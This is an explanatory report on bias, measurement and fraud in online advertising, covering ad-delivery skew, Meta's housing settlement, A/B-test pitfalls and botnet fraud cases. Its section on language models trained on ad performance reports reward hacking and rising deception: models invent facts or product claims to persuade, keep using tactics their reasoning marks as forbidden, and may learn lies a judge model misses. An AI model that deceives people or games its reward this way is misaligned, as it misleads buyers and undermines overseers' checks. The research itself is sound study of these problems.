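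An advertiser could correct the imbalance by running a separate campaign for women with its own budget. When the researchers tried this, Facebook rejected the ad, because its rules against discrimination did not allow a job ad to exclude either sex.

### Identical targeting, different pictures

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested the price explanation by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. One would expect this if women cost more to reach, since an ad with a small budget loses more of the expensive auctions.

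The researchers then kept the budget fixed and changed the ad. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% male, while the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% female, although the platform had the same instructions for both. Most of the difference came from the picture. With only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male, and adding the headline and text changed little.

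The system might have learned this from early clicks or classified the pictures before anyone responded. Two further tests point to classification. In one, the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women in the audiences had reversed, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked. In the other, they made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the image data. Among all American users, invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects went to an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for stereotypically female subjects. The visible versions reached similar audiences. People could not have reacted to differences they couldn't see, so software must have sorted the images.

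The same thing happened with job ads. Ali and colleagues targeted ads for 11 kinds of work at the same people at the same time, with five pictures for each kind. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black.

Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of white voters from some television markets and Black voters from others. Facebook's breakdown by market then showed roughly how many people of each race had seen an ad. They also ran the housing ads with the markets reversed, in case the regions themselves made a difference.

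The job ads competed for the same people at the same time, so competition from other advertisers can't explain why their audiences differed. An employer with a single ad may learn from its report that 85% of viewers were women, but without a second ad to compare, it can't tell how a different picture or job would have changed the audience.

Ali and colleagues wrote these job ads themselves and told Facebook to optimize for clicks, so the tests can't establish how skewed job ads are in general. They also don't show that Facebook predicted clicks badly, since women may really have been more likely to click on the cashier ad. But an employer wants good applicants, and American law restricts discrimination in job and housing ads even when discriminating would bring more clicks.

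### The settlement that limited skew in housing ads

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex, and affected people differently according to them. Meta settled within a week and denied liability in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

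Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. It starts with the people who fit the advertiser's targeting and calculates what share of all the ads they saw in the past 30 days went to each group. This is the eligible share. It then calculates what share of the housing ad's impressions went to each group, and compares the two:

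variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, and an ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance (not the statistical measure of the same name) is 10%. To reduce it, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids so that the ad is more likely to win auctions for the group that has seen too little of it. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

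The agreement set targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the figures every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Limit on variance | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
|---|---|---|
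| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, which is unsurprising because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data, but it did not buy ads to see who was shown them. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent.

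Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads, ran them for 24 hours each, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which turned the system on. None of the ads was really for housing, because leaving the label off a real housing ad breaks Meta's rules. In the 18 pairs that measured race, every unlabelled ad had a variance above 10% and every labelled one was below it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average of the labelled ads, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. But the effect is also visible without that estimate. The audience for one hair product ad was 60% to 65% Black without the label and 43% to 44% Black with it.

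The labelled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups that the system was balancing. Guidehouse could not have found this, because it received no information about costs. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

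Variance is a proxy for equal access to housing, and a company could meet the targets without providing much of it. The formula counts impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score if the eligible shares are equal. The targets also count a tiny ad the same as a huge one. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues showed that if Meta used its allowance of 19% of ads to leave out the largest ones, almost 79% of all impressions would not be subject to the 10% limit on racial variance. They do not claim that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's calculation would not have detected it.

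*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) describes how Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. The system had no court-ordered targets in those categories and seems to have had less effect. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, the audience was still 55% to 60% Black. They repeated this test only three times per category, with a single product.

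Under the Justice Department's agreement with Meta, court oversight ran until 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended that term, the targets no longer bind Meta, although the Fair Housing Act still does. The latest compliance report on the Justice Department's case page covers the period up to August 2024. The settlement did not cover education ads. In July 2025, a court in Washington, D.C. let a lawsuit proceed that accuses Meta of disproportionately showing for-profit college ads to Black users, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *D.C. Court Allows ERC's Lawsuit Against Meta Over Algorithmic Bias to Proceed* (2025).

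### A/B tests that send two ads to two audiences

The same sorting can mislead an advertiser that only wants to know which of two ads is better. Platforms offer A/B tests for this purpose. The platform divides users at random into two groups and assigns one ad to each. Within each group, however, the delivery system still chooses who sees the ad, and it selects different kinds of people for different ads. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) calls this "divergent delivery".

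In *Market Researchers and Online Advertisers, Are A-B Tests Leading You Astray?*, Stone illustrates the problem with a landscaping company that specialises in native plants and saving water. Suppose the company tests ad A, with a photo of a gravel garden, against ad B, with a photo of roses, and each ad reaches 10,000 people. The platform's software associates roses with gardening, but not gravel, so it shows ad B to a larger number of keen gardeners.

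| | Ad A (gravel) | Ad B (roses) |
|---|---|---|
| Keen gardeners who saw it | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Their click rate | 5% | 4% |
| Other people who saw it | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Their click rate | 1% | 0.8% |
| Total clicks | 180 | 272 |

Ad B gets 51% more clicks and wins the test, although both gardeners and other people prefer ad A. If each ad had reached 5,000 gardeners and 5,000 others, ad A would have won by 300 clicks to 240.

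The platform reports only the totals. Breaking them down by age or sex would not help much, because the system selects people by many characteristics that the platform doesn't disclose. Adding a holdout group for each ad would correctly measure that ad's effect on its own audience, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the two audiences would still differ.

If the company plans to run the winning ad on the same platform with the same delivery system, 272 clicks against 180 is still a reasonable forecast. But it would be a mistake to conclude that customers like roses better and redesign the website or print brochures accordingly. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, object mainly to people presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments, and they want academic researchers to disclose how their tests worked. Academics have made this mistake too,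 and Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025), in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, report that marketing research increasingly relies on these tools.

### Worse search results, more revenue

Platforms can avoid this problem when they test their own products, because they control what randomly chosen users see. Some of these tests have shown that a metric the company was trying to increase could rise for a bad reason.

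*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known case, in which a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's managers judged Bing's performance by both measures. People searched again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful than the results.

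Kohavi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = queries per session × sessions per user × number of users

Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging a search engine mainly by sessions per user, where a session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. More sessions per user usually means that people find the search engine worth coming back to, while more queries per session may mean that they are struggling. Total queries can therefore rise after a change that makes the search engine worse. If people need 15% more queries per session but have 4% fewer sessions, total queries rise by about 10% (1.15 × 0.96 = 1.104).

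If the bug had affected everyone, the increase in queries and revenue would have looked like good news on a dashboard. The comparison group showed that the bug had caused the increase, but not that the increase was bad. The engineers knew it was bad because they could see that the search results were poor. A team that looked only at queries and revenue could have launched a subtler change, such as a slightly less relevant ranking, as an improvement.

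### How Google measured ad blindness

A test can also mislead if it ends too soon. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads, which is called ad blindness, but this may take months. Suppose a search engine shows two ads per search, people click on 5% of them, and each click earns $1, so a thousand searches bring in $100. If it raises the number of ads to an average of 2.5 per search and the click rate falls to 4.4%, revenue rises to $110 and the test looks like a success. But if users gradually learn to ignore the ads and the click rate falls to 3.8%, revenue ends up at $95.

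Running the test for longer does not isolate this learning. The group that sees more ads clicks on a smaller share of them from the first day because it has more ads to choose from, and the season and the advertisers also change during the test. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two methods that Google used to separate the learning from the immediate effect.

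In the first method, Google shows two groups different numbers of ads for some months, then shows both groups the same pages. Any remaining difference in click rates must come from what people learned earlier. In the second, one group sees extra ads every day, and Google compares it each day with a new random sample of people seeing the extra ads for the first time. Both groups see the same kind of page on the same day, so a difference in their click rates measures learning while the experiment is still running.

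Google found that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen and of the pages those ads led to. Better ads made people more likely to click in future, an effect the researchers call "ads sightedness". They built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measurements available early in a test, so that Google did not have to wait months for every decision. Google then gave ad quality more weight in its search auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. Hohnhold and colleagues argue that such cuts can maintain or raise long-term revenue.

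An ordinary revenue report would have made the cut look like a mistake, because the loss comes immediately and the benefit later. The methods identify people by browser cookies, and anyone who deletes their cookies drops out of the long-term group, so Google probably underestimated how much people learn. The predictions are also calibrated on past experiments, and search pages have changed since the 2015 study, so Google would have to repeat the long experiments to know whether the model still holds. The results cover Google's long-term revenue and its users' satisfaction, but not whether the ads made money for advertisers.

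### Feedback loops that a test of users misses

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied the software that places ads on Bing. They found that ordinary records were a poor way to predict what would happen if Microsoft changed the software. Their example in the table shows how often people clicked on the first ad when a page had at least two ads above the search results.

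| Predicted click rate of the second ad | All pages | Pages with a weak first ad | Pages with a strong first ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

When pages are split by the strength of the first ad, that ad gets fewer clicks in both groups if the second ad is more attractive, as one would expect from a competitor. The totals for all pages show the opposite, but they are misleading because someone who is ready to buy tends to get two strong ads and to click more. There could be other hidden causes, and no amount of splitting rules them all out.

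Bottou and colleagues' solution is to have the software randomise some of its own decisions, much as Lewis and Wong later proposed for bids. For example, Bing requires an ad to reach a certain score before it appears above the search results. If the software varies that threshold slightly at random and records the probability of each choice, analysts can estimate the effect of a different policy from the same records:

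estimated result = average of (observed result × probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the old one)

Suppose the software used a low threshold on half of all pages and a high threshold on the other half, and pages averaged 0.30 ad clicks with the low threshold and 0.25 with the high one. To estimate the result of using the low threshold on 80% of pages, analysts count each low-threshold page 1.6 times and each high-threshold page 0.4 times, which gives 0.29 clicks per page. They can evaluate many policies this way without running a new experiment for each. But the records contain no data on thresholds the software never tried.

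The same problem affects the model that predicts clicks, which is trained on ads that an earlier version selected. If the earlier version underestimated a good ad, the ad rarely appeared, so the new version has little data to correct the mistake. A dashboard that compares predictions with actual clicks may still show high accuracy, because it includes only the ads that appeared. Showing some ads at random provides the missing data but leads to a few worse choices.

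Advertisers create a slower feedback loop. If Bing changes its auction in a way that raises the price of clicks, revenue may rise at first and then fall as advertisers lower their bids. An experiment that divides users at random can't measure this, because an advertiser usually sets one bid for both groups and reacts to the average result across them. Bottou and colleagues estimate the eventual effect of small changes with an economic model in which advertisers adjust their bids until one more click costs what it is worth to them. They can use randomised data to estimate how clicks and prices respond to a bid, but the forecast still depends on the assumption that advertisers know what a click is worth.

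## Language models trained on ad performance

The bidders and delivery systems described so far work with ads that people have written, so they can show a misleading ad more often but can't create one. A language model can write the ads too, and companies can train it on the same records of clicks and sales. It may then learn to make whatever claims attract buyers, true or not.

### How Meta turned clicks into a reward

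Since November 2023, Meta has offered advertisers a tool called Text Generation. The advertiser types some ad text, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five to run. The first version of the model imitated sample rewrites of existing ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a successor, AdLlama, to get more clicks.

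The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several human-written texts with the same picture and targeting. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of such texts, each with at least 2,000 impressions, and marked the one with the higher click rate as the better text. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives every text a score r. The scores predict which of two texts will do better:

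P(text 1 gets the higher click rate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A text that scores one point more than another has a predicted 73% chance of beating it. The finished reward model picked the better text in about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the data probably explains some of the errors. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2% and each gets 2,000 impressions, the worse one will get more clicks about a third of the time. Divergent delivery may also contribute, since a text can win because the platform showed it to people who click more.

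In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote ads, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring ads more likely. The quantity to maximise was:

reward model's score − β × drift from the starting model − α × length of the text

Jiang and colleagues added the last term because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. Even so, after a certain point in training, the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. This is called reward hacking: a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The researchers dealt with it by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and human ratings of a small sample of ads to choose which saved version of the model to use. People notice repetitive text immediately, but they could easily miss a plausible false claim about a product they don't know.

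### A test with 35,000 advertisers

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks from 16 February 2024 by randomly assigning 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate sample ads. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13% for this gain, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain.

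These advertisers also created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. AdLlama's texts may not account for all the additional clicks, however, because Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best and had more to choose from.

The paper calls the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but it does not report sales data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click rate is a proxy for the conversion rate, which they did not use because purchases are rare and the data are noisy. Suppose an ad gets 100,000 impressions. At a click rate of 3.1%, it gets 3,100 clicks, and if 4% of those lead to a purchase, the advertiser makes 124 sales. At 3.3%, the ad gets 200 more clicks, but if those come from curious people who don't buy, an advertiser that pays per click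 would pay 6.5% more for the same 124 sales.

The test also had no group without ads, so it can't measure how many additional sales the ads caused. The researchers did not report whether the generated ads were accurate. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran. Honest advertisers could therefore remove false claims, but advertisers that profit from exaggeration had little reason to.

The test is now more than two years old, and AdLlama was a small model even then. Some newer designs use a reward closer to the sale. For example, *RELATE* (2026) trains a model to write ads using a reward that combines the text's quality and diversity with its conversion rate. The reward does not include the ad's incremental effect.

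### Sales pitches for simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to sell also makes it more deceptive, which Meta's test did not examine. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, with instructions to stay true to the description. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies. Each customer read two pitches, commented on them and chose one.

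El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the customers' comments, which may reveal what they liked about a pitch. After training on 1,024 products, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 other products.

| Model and training method | Customers' choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged as deceptive before training | After training |
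|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the sales increase, which means 6.3 percentage points above an even split, and raised deception by only 5.7%. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise in deception, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand.

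Even that increase may be noise. El and Zou had another model, GPT-4o, check the pitches for deception three times. In the first check, it flagged 18 of Llama's pitches before training and 28 after training with text feedback. In each of the other two, it flagged 26 before and 26 after. Qwen's deception rose more in relative terms, but its sales hardly improved, so its results don't show a trade-off between sales and honesty.

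The better evidence comes from an experiment in the appendix, which El and Zou repeated with customers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. These customers chose the pitch from Llama with text feedback 57.1% of the time, and the share of its pitches flagged as deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Deception was higher in all three checks after training than in any of the three before it. The other three combinations of model and method also improved sales with these customers, but their increases in deception were within the variation between checks.

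El and Zou's measure of deception is another weakness. They asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice, not whether every claim in it matched the product description. In one of their examples, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. The claim was unsupported, but it may have been true. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 sales pitches. That sample is too small to detect an error rate of one or two per cent, which would be enough to distort results of this size.

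El and Zou also tested the sales gain on people, showing 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, so the gain wasn't limited to simulated customers. However, participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They never received the products, so they couldn't check the pitches against them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may recognise false claims and punish them, which could make deception less profitable.

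They also trained models to write election speeches and social media posts, with mixed results. Training Qwen with text feedback nearly tripled the share of its posts containing numbers that were not in the source article, from 1.7% to 4.8%. The same training reduced Llama's share from 7.8% to 5.5%.

### Larger effects in 2026

A study published a year later found a much larger effect, although it was not a replication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to play prosecutors in historical London criminal trials. Another language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the change in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easier to identify than in a sales pitch.

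With a sceptical juror, the models invented about one fact per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also invented more facts after training when they played a seller persuading somebody to view a house, a task they had not trained on.

Wei and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, but it differs from what happened during AdLlama's training, where the reward model overrated repetitive ads. A test with real users would probably have exposed that mistake. The invented evidence did persuade the juror, so the reward measured persuasion correctly, but the objective didn't include truth. Similarly, an A/B test that counts clicks won't catch a false claim that people click on. AdLlama and an ordinary bidder both optimize a learned proxy, but a model that writes ads can increase the proxy by saying something false and persuasive.

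Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that bargaining agents became more deceptive when trained to maximise their own gains, even though the reward did not refer to deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in deception after 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards business goals, but warns that other kinds of training could still have an effect.

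Wei and colleagues also tested several remedies. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. The models kept using tactics that their written reasoning identified as forbidden. Training the models to recognise fabrications brought their accuracy at that task close to 100% but barely changed how many forbidden tactics they used.

Penalties worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic, so a lie that raised the probability of conviction by 0.2 no longer increased the reward. This cut the number of forbidden tactics the models used by more than half, though the penalties worked less well against false claims than against threats and other kinds of pressure. The models also became less persuasive than those trained without penalties. The language model that assigned the penalties also counted the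 violations afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from models learning to write lies that it doesn't detect.

### Generated ads in use and who checks them

Ad platforms now build text generation into their ordinary tools. Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026) reports that Meta introduced new text generation and ad testing features in June 2026. Its tools generate several versions of an ad to find the one that performs best. By October, Meta was also testing better conversational guidance for advertisers, according to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio where marketers can make versions of a video by changing its length, sound, captions or ending.

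The number of ads that language models write is harder to establish. According to Marketing Dive, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that Meta's fully automated ad products had passed an annual revenue rate of $60 billion. That figure includes Advantage+ campaigns, in which a person may still have written the ad.

Researchers are also designing systems that put ads inside chatbot answers. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains one model to choose the ads and write the answer around them. The model's reward is based on predicted clicks, with a penalty for too many ads or bad formatting. According to the paper, developers could add accuracy to the reward, but its experiments leave it out.

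Platforms ban misleading ads, but a reviewer who sees only the ad can't verify a claim such as what a watch case is made of. One possible check is to compare the ad with the page it links to. *Interactor* (2026), a system for writing search ads, includes this comparison in its reward along with predicted clicks. A language model judges whether the ad matches the page, and it agreed with human annotators on more than 80% of 200 examples. The check can catch a claim that the software added, but not a false claim already on the advertiser's page.

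Another approach is to make false claims reduce sales. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings. When the models were under pressure to beat competitors, 63% to 80% of their listings contained invented features, despite an instruction to be honest. This rate is far higher than El and Zou's roughly 2%, partly because the simulation had a complete list of each product's true features and counted any other feature as invented.

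The platform in the simulation doesn't know which claims are true and sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a seller's rating by:

penalty = c × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − τ), or zero if complaints are below τ

Here c sets the overall severity, and τ is slightly above the complaint rate that an honest seller would get by chance. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5% and λ at 3.6, with ratings from 0 to 1. A seller with a 6% complaint rate therefore pays no penalty. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a seller with a perfect rating loses 2.7 times as much as one with a rating of 0.2. The penalty is higher for highly rated sellers because buyers trust them more and are less likely to notice and report a false claim.

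The models invented far fewer features when doing so reduced their sales, but this depended on adding a short note to a model's instructions after each fall in its rating, telling it to reconsider what it had been doing. In a real marketplace, sellers would have to add such a note to their software, or train it on sales over a period long enough to include the drop in sales from a bad rating.

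## Measurements and prosecutions of fake audiences

Most of the clicks and purchases in the experiments described so far came from real people. Fraudsters fake the records that advertisers pay for, with no real people involved. When ad companies learn to recognise one kind of fake record, fraudsters usually switch to one that is harder to check.

Researchers can estimate how much traffic is fake, but they can rarely trace who earned the money or prove that anyone meant to deceive. Prosecutors can do both, because they can seize servers and obtain bank records. But they catch only some fraudsters and count only the losses they can document.

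| Period | What advertisers paid for | How fraudsters faked it | What exposed it | Defence | Fraudsters' next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | Clicks | Scripts and hired people clicked on ads | Many clicks from one address | Ad networks stopped charging for suspicious clicks | Spreading clicks over infected home computers |
| About 2009–2013 | Clicks, at prices that depended on later sales | Infected computers clicked in the background | Nonsense ads, and changes in traffic when Microsoft disrupted a botnet | Lower prices for clicks that rarely led to sales | Diverting real shoppers to ads |
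| 2014–2018 | Views of ads on well-known sites | Bots loaded ads on counterfeit pages | Traffic records and samples of malware | Arrests, and public lists of authorised sellers | Running their own sites and apps |
| 2018–2025 | Views in apps and on televisions | Apps hid ads, and other devices posed as televisions | Journalists and security firms | Seller lists for apps, and removal from app stores | Hiding the fraud from app reviewers |
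| 2026 | Sales leads | Bots fill in forms | Sales staff who contact the leads | Filters, and bidding on completed sales | Not yet clear |

### Ads that nobody should want to click

Ad networks are companies that place ads on publishers' sites. When an advertiser pays by the click, the network typically passes about 70% of the price to the publisher. Early fraudsters used simple scripts or hired people to click on ads on their own pages. After ad networks learned to spot long runs of clicks from one address, fraudsters began to use botnets, networks of infected computers that they control remotely.

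Whether a click is genuine depends on what the person wanted, which servers don't record. In *Fighting Online Click-Fraud Using Bluff Ads*, Haddadi (2010) proposed mixing ordinary ads with ads that people have no reason to click on. Anyone who clicks on many of these is probably a bot. To check that real people ignore such ads, Haddadi ran two ads on Google's British search pages for three weeks, both aimed at women interested in travel to Asia. The travel ad got two clicks from 264 views, and an ad about internet routing got none from 140. This is weak evidence, because an ad as attractive as the travel ad would also have got no clicks from 140 views about a third of the time. Haddadi also expected fraudsters to train bots to recognise irrelevant ads.

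In *Measuring and Fingerprinting Click-Spam in Ad Networks* (2012), Dave, Guha and Zhang used the idea on a larger scale. They bought 216 ads on ten ad networks, including Google, Bing and Facebook. Each real ad had a control ad with the same targeting but five random English words as its text. The control ads got about 30,000 clicks, for which the networks charged about $1,000. The researchers investigated 26% of the control-ad clicks on the better-known networks and judged them all invalid. Those networks had typically waived the charge for only 6% to 20% of clicks.

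To estimate the share of invalid clicks on an ordinary ad, Dave and colleagues sent some visitors through an extra page, where they had to wait or click a link before reaching the advertiser's site. Uninterested visitors are more likely to give up there. Suppose 1,000 clicks lead straight to the site and bring 60 purchases. An identical ad leads to the extra page, and 300 visitors get past it and make 45 purchases. Only 50 visitors from a control ad with the same number of views get past the page, so about 250 of the 300 are genuine, and the 45 buyers are 18% of those. If genuine visitors who come directly buy at the same rate, there are 60 ÷ 0.18, or about 333, of them, so about two-thirds of the 1,000 clicks are invalid.

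This calculation assumes that people who click through the extra page are no more likely to buy than other genuine visitors. If they are more likely to buy, the method overstates the fraud. For instance, if only 12% of genuine direct visitors buy something, there were 500 of them instead of 333. Dave and colleagues found that the waiting page and the link page gave similar estimates, although they turned away very different numbers of people, which supports the assumption. They had nothing to sell, so instead of purchases they counted visitors who stayed for five seconds and moved the mouse, both of which later bots could imitate.

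For two of three keywords on search ads, the estimates roughly matched what Google and Bing had charged for. The match was much worse for mobile ads. One network charged for over a third of the clicks, though more than 95% of visitors left within a second. On another, people clicked on an ad made of random words about as often as on the real ad, and the network charged for most of those clicks. The mobile results are only suggestive, because no mobile ad attracted the 25 or so engaged visitors that the method needs. They are also from 2012, when mobile advertising was new.

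Dave and colleagues write "click-spam" instead of "click fraud" because a fraudulent motive is hard to prove. At least 2% of the clicks on control ads came from phone games that required players to tap near the ad, for example to squash an ant. The developer may have intended players to hit the ad by mistake, or may have designed the screen badly. A family of fake question-and-answer sites produced 18% of the clicks on search control ads. These sites bought cheap clicks from one network, showed the visitors more expensive ads from another and kept the difference. As far as the researchers could tell, this broke neither network's rules.

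In another case, people who mistyped a bank's web address reached an unused domain that automatically clicked on the bank's own ad, which sent them to the bank's site. The bank paid for the click, but the ad had no incremental effect because these people were already trying to reach the site. No test of whether a visitor is human would detect this, since the visitors were real people who behaved like ordinary customers.

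Such cases led the researchers to look at publishers' income as well as their visitors' behaviour. Dave, Guha and Zhang argue in *ViceROI* that click-spam must be more profitable than honest publishing, or nobody would take the risk. An ad network can therefore search for publishers with abnormally high returns. Fraudsters can avoid detection by earning less, but that also limits the damage they do.

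### A botnet that sent real shoppers

An ad network can also make fake clicks less profitable by paying publishers according to what visitors do after clicking. This practice, called smart pricing, was an early form of automated bidding on conversions. Suppose two publishers each send 100 genuine visitors, and ten of each group buy something, but one publisher adds 100 fake clicks. That publisher's conversion rate is 5% instead of 10%, so the network pays it half as much per click. The fake clicks earn the publisher no extra money, as long as they never lead to conversions.

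The operators of a botnet called ZeroAccess found a way around smart pricing. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs that the botnet installed on infected computers, which numbered an estimated 1.9 million in August 2013. One clicked on ads in a hidden browser window and did nothing on the advertiser's page, so smart pricing could work against it. The other waited until the computer's owner searched for something and clicked on a result, then sent that person to a related advertiser instead. Some of these people might buy something, which would keep the publisher's conversion rate up.

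Pearce and colleagues wanted to know how much money the ZeroAccess botnet made, but a chain of resellers often separated the publisher from the advertiser, and no company in the chain could see all the payments. In December 2013, Microsoft tried to shut the botnet down with help from Europol and the FBI. The researchers searched a large ad network's click records for traffic sellers whose clicks changed in step with the shutdown and the operators' response. They identified 54 accounts that got most of their traffic from the botnet. The reasoning resembles eBay's, except that the audience was turned off instead of the ads.

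From these accounts, the researchers estimated that the fraud produced about a million fake clicks a day and that advertisers lost around $100,000 a day. They warn that this is a rough extrapolation from one network to the whole market. An earlier estimate of $2.7 million a month is similar, at about $90,000 a day. The shutdown did not last. According to Dark Reading's *ZeroAccess Click-Fraud Botnet Back In Action Again*, the botnet resumed work after six months, though on a smaller scale.

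### Methbot and 3ve

Fraudsters who earn money from views instead of clicks don't need anybody to visit the advertiser's site. Video ads are especially attractive to these fraudsters because advertisers pay more for them than for ordinary display ads. White Ops, a company that sells bot detection, noticed a small operation of this kind in September 2015 and named it Methbot. It began to grow quickly in October 2016, and White Ops published its findings that December.

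Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian living in Bulgaria, ran the scheme through an advertising network called Media Methane. Other networks paid Media Methane to place ads on publishers' websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, Media Methane instead used more than 2,000 rented servers in Dallas and the Netherlands to load the ads on blank pages. It claimed that the pages belonged to more than 6,000 real publishers, including *The New York Times*.

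The software imitated the signs that ad companies used to recognise people. It moved a fake mouse, stopped videos midway and appeared to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them under the names of large internet providers, so that the servers looked like home computers. These signs were all proxies for a real person, and the fraudsters could fake them easily once they knew about them.

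While Google and White Ops were assessing Methbot, they noticed a small botnet that later became part of a larger operation, which they called 3ve. Their report, *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), describes three sub-operations that used different methods. Two ran from data centres, and the third used up to 700,000 infected computers at a time. Together they counterfeited more than 10,000 websites and sold ad space through more than 60,000 accounts, so blocking one account or address achieved little.

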